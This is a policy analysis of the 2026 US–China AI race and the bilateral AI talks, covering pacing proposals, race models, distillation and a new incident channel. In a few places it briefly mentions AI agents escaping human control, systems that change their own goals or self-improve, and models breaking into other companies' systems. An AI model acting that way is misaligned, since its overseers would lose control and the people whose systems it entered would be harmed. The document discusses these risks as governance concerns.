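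The table also assumes that Chinese labs would keep the same pace if American labs slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges this. It compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader, out of the wind. Besides distilling American models, Chinese labs can use methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price.

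The article draws on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese labs. Based on past trends, that should give them a lead of about 13 months, but IFP estimated that distillation cuts the lead by about half, to about 6.5 months. This is close to the lead Epoch AI measured.

If copying closes half the gap, Chinese labs would have to make as much as twice the progress on their own once American labs stopped producing better models. They could still learn from models already released, so the true figure would fall between the first two columns below. The last column shows the opposite case, in which AI doubles the speed of Chinese research during the American pause.

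| Lead | Full stop if Chinese labs keep their speed | If copying closes half the gap | If AI doubles the speed of Chinese research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | Up to 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | Up to 16 months | 4 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | Up to 36 months | 9 months |

With copying, an eight-month lead might just be enough for Amodei's purposes. But IFP had little evidence, and part of it came from DeepSeek's own experiments in distilling R1. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data Chinese labs collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, the measured lead should grow towards 13 months even without an American slowdown, and a slowdown would then take little more away from Chinese labs, so the gain can't be counted twice. The reduction may not last, because the safeguards hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes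 or the commands it runs, and Chinese labs can learn a lot about programming from those.

American labs could also slow down by using fewer chips. Going from two to sixteen takes three doublings, so on IFP's figures each doubling of computing power adds about 3.25 months to the lead. If American labs gave up half their computing power, their lead before copying would fall from 13 months to just under 10. If copying still closed half the gap, the measured lead would fall from 6.5 months to about five. ChinaTalk concludes that limits of this kind would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it, and that the United States could therefore regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

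Holding finished models back for longer would reduce the American lead even less. If American companies waited another six months before each release, Chinese labs would have to wait another six months to learn from the new model. The delay would give the companies more time for testing, but it isn't pacing, because they would keep building more capable models in private.

### If AI speeds up AI research

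An eight-month lead lasts four months if Chinese labs double their speed. This is a particular problem for a rule limiting the use of AI to automate research, because a country that ignored the rule would gain on one that obeyed it.

But automation may help the leader more. AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and American labs have far more chips. If automation had doubled the speed of American labs and not yet affected Chinese ones, American labs could return to their old speed without losing any of their lead. That would fit Amodei's remark that progress "will still seem fast" under his plan. Once Chinese labs had automated their research too, the same slowdown would start to reduce the American lead. American companies would therefore lose the least ground by slowing down early, while people still do most of the research at Chinese labs.

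### Why a close rival makes the leader less careful

Amodei's rule gives the time available to a leader, but a leader might not use that time for safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how a rival's closeness affects a leader's choice. Their model rests on these assumptions:

- Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, and each chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
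- Precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
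- In the version closest to today's race, every team knows how capable the others are.

Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success. It will therefore hold back as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to:

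*s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

In the paper, the leader always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to lower its own safety level and overtake it.

The model measures the lead by how much safety a rival would have to give up to catch up, so applying it to months requires another assumption. Suppose that complete precautions take 12 months longer than none. A three-month lead is then 0.25, and the results are:

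| Lead | Δ | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 8 months | 0.67 | 33% | 0% |
| 18 months | 1.5 | 0% | 0% |

The percentages depend on the invented 12 months and are not forecasts. The pattern supports Amodei's wish for a longer lead, but it also shows that halving enmity makes the leader as safe as doubling the lead does. Only the follower's enmity matters in this calculation, so if American chip controls widened the lead but made Beijing much more afraid of an American victory, they could leave the leader no more careful than before.

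The second-placed team could also be American. If OpenAI and Anthropic are a month apart, each has to worry about the other long before it worries about DeepSeek. That is a good argument for Amodei's second step, because American companies can use their joint lead over China for safety only if they first stop racing each other.

### Whether rivals can hold back without a treaty

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. With two teams at full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability and 67% if both teams know both. This seems to count against embedded evaluators, because rivals could learn from their reports how close the race is.

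But in this model each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), pointed out this limitation. In a reply to the pacing proposal, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the two economists let a pair of firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. They found three cases:

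- If the danger is low, both firms race.
- If it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is high, holding back is stable and unrestrained racing by both is not.

They wrote about companies but thought the results might apply to the United States and China. Faster safety research makes it easier for firms to hold back. In one of their examples, where safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the boundaries between the three cases lie at 0.5 and 1 on the model's scale of danger. When safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so both firms hold back at a much lower level of danger.

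In this model, when the leader holds back, the follower catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does. Amodei wanted to prevent that. A follower that has caught up has as much to lose from a disaster as the leader, so it has a reason to slow down too. But it will slow down only if it agrees about the danger, and nothing in China's AI Plus plan suggests that Beijing shares Amodei's fears.

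Transparency helps in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases an AI model, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and in the moderate case holding back works only if that delay is short enough. Evaluators inside American companies would shorten the delay between those companies, but not the delay in responding to a Chinese lab that didn't let them in.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion than Fudenberg and Koh do. In its model, players who would all suffer from the same disaster race no matter how large the disaster would be. Convincing Beijing of the danger might therefore not be enough, because each side would also need to believe that its own restraint could prevent the disaster.

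### The replies from Washington and the AI companies

Trump answered the next day, at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States led China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that the government could add guardrails but didn't specify any, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of things that he said wouldn't happen. When asked, he denied that he was minimising the risks.

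Trump and Amodei agreed that America was ahead and should stay ahead, but Amodei wanted to give up some of that lead for safety and Trump did not. Trump's slogan applies equally to a lead of three months or 18 months, so a better estimate of the lead was unlikely to change his mind. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further than Trump four days before the essay. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. In the Armstrong model, that view corresponds to enmity close to 1. Bessent was also partly defending new data centres against local opposition, which gave him a reason to stress the danger.

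Bessent was more measured before a House committee a few days after the essay. He said the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI, which is not necessarily the fastest, but he also warned that the large labs must not capture their regulators. He told the committee it mattered "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. By early October he was criticising "alarmism" while conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported. Within a month, he had treated China both as a rival to beat and as a government to deal with.

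The heads of rival companies were much friendlier to the idea. Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman all supported it, and Altman said OpenAI would let in independent evaluators too. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also suggested Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Neither of the two main risks Altman named depends on China getting ahead. They were that people would lose control of AI and that one person or company would gain too much power through it, Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*.

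In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but didn't want the industry to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position could benefit if everyone slowed down, though this is a reason to have governments enforce the limits rather than to reject them.

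### Beijing's reply

Stan reported that China's Commerce Ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Stan observed that the ministry had treated an executive's personal blog post as White House policy. The White House had just rejected the main proposal, though it shared Amodei's wish to stay ahead.

The state newspaper Global Times gathered Chinese researchers to make the case at greater length. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while asking for restrictions on chips, computing power and models to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

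Xiang had found a real tension in the plan. The second step works better if America's lead is large, so Amodei wanted tougher controls. But tougher controls give Chinese officials more reason to see the third step as a way to lock in American dominance. Amodei could answer that a country with a small lead has little to offer in a negotiation, and that Washington could later lift the controls in exchange for concessions. His essay asked for the controls first, though, and Beijing had no guarantee that a better offer would follow.

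### Whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous

Amodei's limit matters only if a Chinese lead would be very harmful. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but called the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination. He also asked how China would react if America gained the overwhelming lead that Amodei wanted.

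Bauschard also saw a contradiction in the essay. Amodei feared that AI could escape human control, so Bauschard asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

The two fears are compatible, because AI could give a decisive advantage to whoever controls it and still be hard to control. But Bauschard's question shows that the argument for Amodei's limit lacks a comparison of the two dangers, which it needs to justify setting the limit at exactly the size of the American lead. Someone who thinks that losing control is the greater danger should be willing to slow down by more than the lead, and someone who fears Beijing more should slow down by less. Cybersecurity is the best reason to think that a short Chinese lead would be a real danger, but it supports Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter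 much less convincingly.

### Qian's argument that no lead will feel large enough

People in Washington told Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that the United States should get further ahead before it would feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the obstacle is mainly psychological. When tests show that China is behind, people point to some other advantage that might soon let China catch up, so "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation.

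Sacks is a good example of what she describes, since his estimate of the lead grew but his opposition to regulation stayed the same. But officials also have a rational reason to feel that no lead is large enough. If a country uses eight months of its lead for safety, it no longer has those months as protection against a surprise, so an official who fears surprises will always want more. Amodei's own request for a year or two is at least specific enough to debate.

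Qian examines the inputs that people most often cite as Chinese advantages:

| Input | Why it might favour China | Qian's evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | China has many science and engineering graduates, and some prominent researchers have returned | Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025; Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much |
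| Electricity | China generates about twice as much as the United States | Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips |
| Data | The state collects a great deal, and Chinese apps hold content that foreigners can't reach | Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese companies rarely share data with each other |

On talent, she has good evidence about whether researchers leave America but little about those who never went there. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. That could mean Chinese labs are short of people, or equally that they don't need many to stay within months of the frontier.

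Qian adds that China has less electricity per person than the United States. This is her weakest point, because data centres need spare power nearby, which a per-person figure doesn't measure. Slow grid connections have held American companies back, as the White House's AI Action Plan partly acknowledged. Her point about chips is much stronger, because China can use cheap power to run less efficient processors, but power can't make up for a shortage of processors.

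Her strongest argument is about data. Labs in both countries pretrain on much the same internet data, most of it Western. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while the share for later training rose from about 5% to 55%. Later training needs specialised problems and expert examples, some of which Chinese labs still buy. Records from surveillance cameras are a poor substitute, though they might be more useful for robotics, which language-model tests don't measure.

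Qian separates these inputs from adoption, sales and the use of open-weight models. Those three measures show what a country does with AI, not how fast it can improve its best models. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so their popularity has not yet given them the money to catch up.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives more weight to adoption. It describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's while building them into robots, drones and missile targeting faster than America can. China could then win without ever having the best model. The article still concludes that safety rules would slow America too little to matter, because it estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, worth a lead of one to two years.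 IFP's conversion would make the same advantage worth about 11 months.

If adoption decides the competition with China, America loses less by slowing frontier development, because factories and armies will be using older models anyway. Others conclude the opposite, that America can't risk its lead in models because it has no other lead. For that to be right, a better model would have to make up for America's fewer robots and slower deployment. It might do so in cyber conflict, but that is harder to believe for shipbuilding or drone production.

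These inputs matter more the longer a slowdown lasts. Chinese officials expect to need about ten years to catch up in chip production, according to Astral Codex Ten. Over ten years, more graduates and power stations could give China a lasting advantage, especially once it can make enough chips to use them. Amodei asked for a slowdown of one or two years, in which China could train few new researchers and would still be short of advanced chips.

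## US–China talks on AI in autumn 2026

The last step of Amodei's plan was for democracies to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Thirteen days after he published the plan, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to open a channel for reporting incidents. This was far less than he wanted, but the Trump administration was now treating China as a peer in the third sense, a counterpart to negotiate with, though it still insisted that China was well behind.

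### What the Washington summit produced

In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi discussed AI consultations but did not settle on a format. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Fakti.bg's *Besant proposes new mechanism for artificial intelligence between the US and China*. The two presidents agreed to a channel of this kind in Washington later that week.

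Each government then published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match almost word for word. Under both, the two countries would set up a channel for incidents and hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next session due in November. China's Commerce Ministry said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that Bessent and He had already held the first session during that month's trade talks.

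The dialogue is part of those trade talks, and the same two men lead both. This means senior officials who meet regularly and report to the presidents run the dialogue. The arrangement also ties AI safety to tariffs and farm exports, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

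VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* pointed out that neither government had explained what counts as an AI incident or which agency would use the channel. Nearly two months later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

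Trump showed little enthusiasm. He said he and Xi had spent little time on AI and had mostly discussed his decision to rename it "super intelligence", or SI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also said it led China by at least a year, perhaps two, and gave this as a reason not to share technology. Most estimates for 2026 put the lead at four to eight months.

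### Whether an unverified alert is worth anything

The channel is supposed to prevent misunderstandings between governments that don't trust each other. Suppose an AI agent running in China attacks an American hospital network, and American officials think it equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate attack. China would send a warning after 90% of accidents, but it might also send a false one to cover a deliberate attack. The numbers are invented:

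| Chance of a false warning if the attack is deliberate | Chance it was deliberate, after a warning | Chance it was deliberate, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 88% |
| 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

A warning from China is useful to American officials as long as China sends honest warnings more reliably than false ones. In the last row of the table, China sends both equally often, so American officials learn nothing from a warning.

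As the last column shows, leaving "incident" undefined is risky because silence looks suspicious once a channel exists. If Chinese officials thought an accident too minor to report and American officials expected a report, the Americans could become more convinced of an attack than they would have been with no channel. The two sides need to agree on a reporting threshold before they can rely on the channel to calm a crisis.

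The two governments also need to hear about incidents before they can tell each other about them, and companies are usually the first to learn that a model has done something dangerous.

### Comparing the two governments' accounts

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Trump announced that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the same day that the two leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both Bessent and Xinhua, China's state news agency.

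| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: name of the technology | The leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | The published text calls it "AI" |
| September: dialogue and incident channel | Agreed; next session "by November" | Agreed; next session "in November" |
| September: aim | Trump wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and said China did too | Xi wanted AI's development "always under human control" |
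| November: rules | "Joint guardrails"; both leaders want "moderate regulations" | Xi told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks |
| November: military use | Humans always involved; no autonomy "for major military actions" | AI should remain "under human control"; no mention of military limits |

The two governments' accounts agree on the dialogue and the channel, the only items both put in writing. American officials described agreements on all the other items, but the Chinese text either gave Xi's own position on them or left them out.

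The "joint guardrails" are the vaguest item. Trump gave no details, and in Shenzhen he had just told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he meant a bilateral arrangement without a global body. But Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, and called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

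Xi had already used the phrase "always under human control" at the White House in September, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Shenzhen wording is almost the same, so it is weak evidence that the second meeting achieved anything new. The phrase is also broad enough to cover a chatbot, a factory robot or a missile.

### Bessent's statement on military decisions

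Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The presidents may have agreed on it in conversation, and China has not denied it. But a September dispute over terminology is a reason for caution. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the text China's State Council published the next day did not include it.

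Even if Bessent reported the conversation accurately, it is hard to tell what the two leaders ruled out. His first phrase covers "any" military decision, while his second covers only "major military actions". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval were enough, a human could launch a swarm of drones that then chose its own targets.

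Both militaries have reasons to prefer the looser reading. On 30 September, between the two summits, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He supported the understanding but warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. If they did, a human could be involved in each decision without really making it.

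Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to the White House statement reported in Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*.

| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or "major military actions" |
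| Who announced it | The White House, in writing | Bessent, in a television interview |
| Published means of checking | None | None |

Bessent's version would be an advance because it covers conventional war, where armies are much more likely to use AI. But the 2024 version is clearer because a nuclear launch is easy to define.

American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and China used it to object to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. The 2026 talks therefore partly restore a contact that the two governments opened under Biden.

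### The case for talking whatever the gap

Supporters of talks argue that both countries can build AI systems whose failures would cause harm abroad, so neither can protect itself with domestic rules alone. Bessent has cited the risks of AI agents that nobody can control and of terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said cooperation was crucial because the two countries were the world's most powerful in both trade and AI.

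The argument for talks holds even if Chinese labs are well behind, because they will probably match today's most dangerous American model before long and may then publish their own model's weights. A larger American lead gives the two governments more time to agree on precautions, but it doesn't remove the need for them.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is a promising subject because it requires little trust between the governments. If Chinese testers learn a better way to test whether a model helps people make pathogens, Americans are safer too, even if Beijing breaks its other promises.

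Gilad Abiri, the Peking University law professor who criticised Trump's AI Action Plan, wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties could prevent some incidents, whereas an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. These duties would also require companies to accept binding rules, which Trump has resisted.

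Before the September summit, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee, called for a much broader international agreement that would ban self-improving AI and add safeguards against using AI to make biological or nuclear weapons. The weapons safeguards fit what Bessent has proposed. A ban on self-improving AI would be far harder to agree on, because labs in both countries are trying to use AI to build better AI, and a country that secretly broke the ban could gain a decisive lead.

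### The case against

Trump is the most powerful sceptic of deeper cooperation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the September summit. Being ahead is a good reason not to share model designs, but a poor one to withhold a warning about a runaway agent, because China would learn very little from the warning about how to build one.

Others doubt that China is a responsible enough partner, a view expressed in a *Washington Examiner* opinion article on the AI race. Verification is the biggest practical problem. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether a human approved a strike or a lab has automated its research. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

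This objection is strong against promises that a country would gain by breaking, such as Khanna's ban, but much weaker against sharing test methods, where a country would gain little by cheating.

The dialogue has given China no extra time so far, because it has not led American labs to pause or Washington to hold back a chip rule. A critic could also object that talks give China time, much as Leavy objected to Amodei's slowdown, and that would be true if either of those things happened while diplomats negotiated.

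The talks add little to China's standing. A dialogue led by a vice-premier and a Treasury secretary presents China as one of two countries that will decide how the world handles AI. Beijing clearly values this, and Guo described the dialogue as resting on respect, fairness and reciprocity. But American officials already grant China that status in their speeches about the AI race. Washington's plans treat China as its main rival, and Trump ranks it second in the world in AI, with no other country close.

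### What Chinese officials and researchers want

On 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked for more dialogue on AI and opposed turning technology into a security and political issue, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). In effect, Beijing wants the talks to continue and the American restrictions to end.

DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes how Chinese researchers at a Hong Kong forum in early December responded to essays that Amodei and Sam Altman had published on 30 November. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, opposed slowing the industry down. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals.

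Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, which has safety standards and compulsory incident reports but keeps developing. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that AI self-improvement had already begun, but he didn't favour a slowdown.

These views overlap with Bessent's more than with Amodei's or Khanna's. Gao's worry about systems that change their own goals is similar to Bessent's about uncontrollable agents, and the compulsory reports Gong wants would give Chinese officials information to share through the new channel. The three men don't speak for Xi, but their views on speed support Trump's claim that China doesn't want to slow down either. The dialogue is therefore much more likely to produce rules for handling accidents than limits on how fast either country develops AI.

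### Negotiating while tightening chip controls

The US rule on renting advanced chips abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent defended both policies on CNBC the next day, calling the AI race and the military understanding "two very different" things. He said competition had nothing to do with keeping a human involved in major operations. In a Reuters report carried by 聯合新聞網, he said that suitable chip controls were in place and that remote access to advanced chips had been restricted.

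The two policies are consistent if the talks are about accidents. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 while Western governments were restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Each side wanted to avoid an accidental war but still be stronger than the other. Greer likewise kept the two policies separate in September, when he said chip controls were not on the agenda for the talks on the alert mechanism.

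The separation would end if Washington wanted limits on capability. Beijing would then have to accept those limits while still short of chips, the tension that Xiang Ligang saw in Amodei's plan. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for chips in return. The ban on Blackwell sales that Congress is considering would make it harder for Trump to offer them.

Bessent also blurred his own distinction when he told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American labs to stay at the frontier. But American models had broken into other companies' systems that year, and the attack that alarmed Amodei involved OpenAI. If American officials expect every dangerous incident to involve a Chinese model, they will be badly prepared to send an alert about one that involves an American model.

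### Where the dialogue stood in early December

American officials gave different impressions of how far the talks had progressed. On the day Bessent described his plans for sharing test methods, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that there was nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

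UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments then set the next session for 27 November. A week after that date, it was still unclear whether the session had taken place. On 4 December, He Lifeng told the American political consultant Ian Bremmer that both countries intended to keep using their economic and trade consultations to settle differences. 24 Chasa's *Хъ Лифън се срещна с президента на „Евразия Груп“ Иън Бремър*, which covers the meeting, doesn't mention AI.

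Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). If China issued a written statement on military AI there, it would be the first confirmation of the agreement Bessent said the two leaders had reached.
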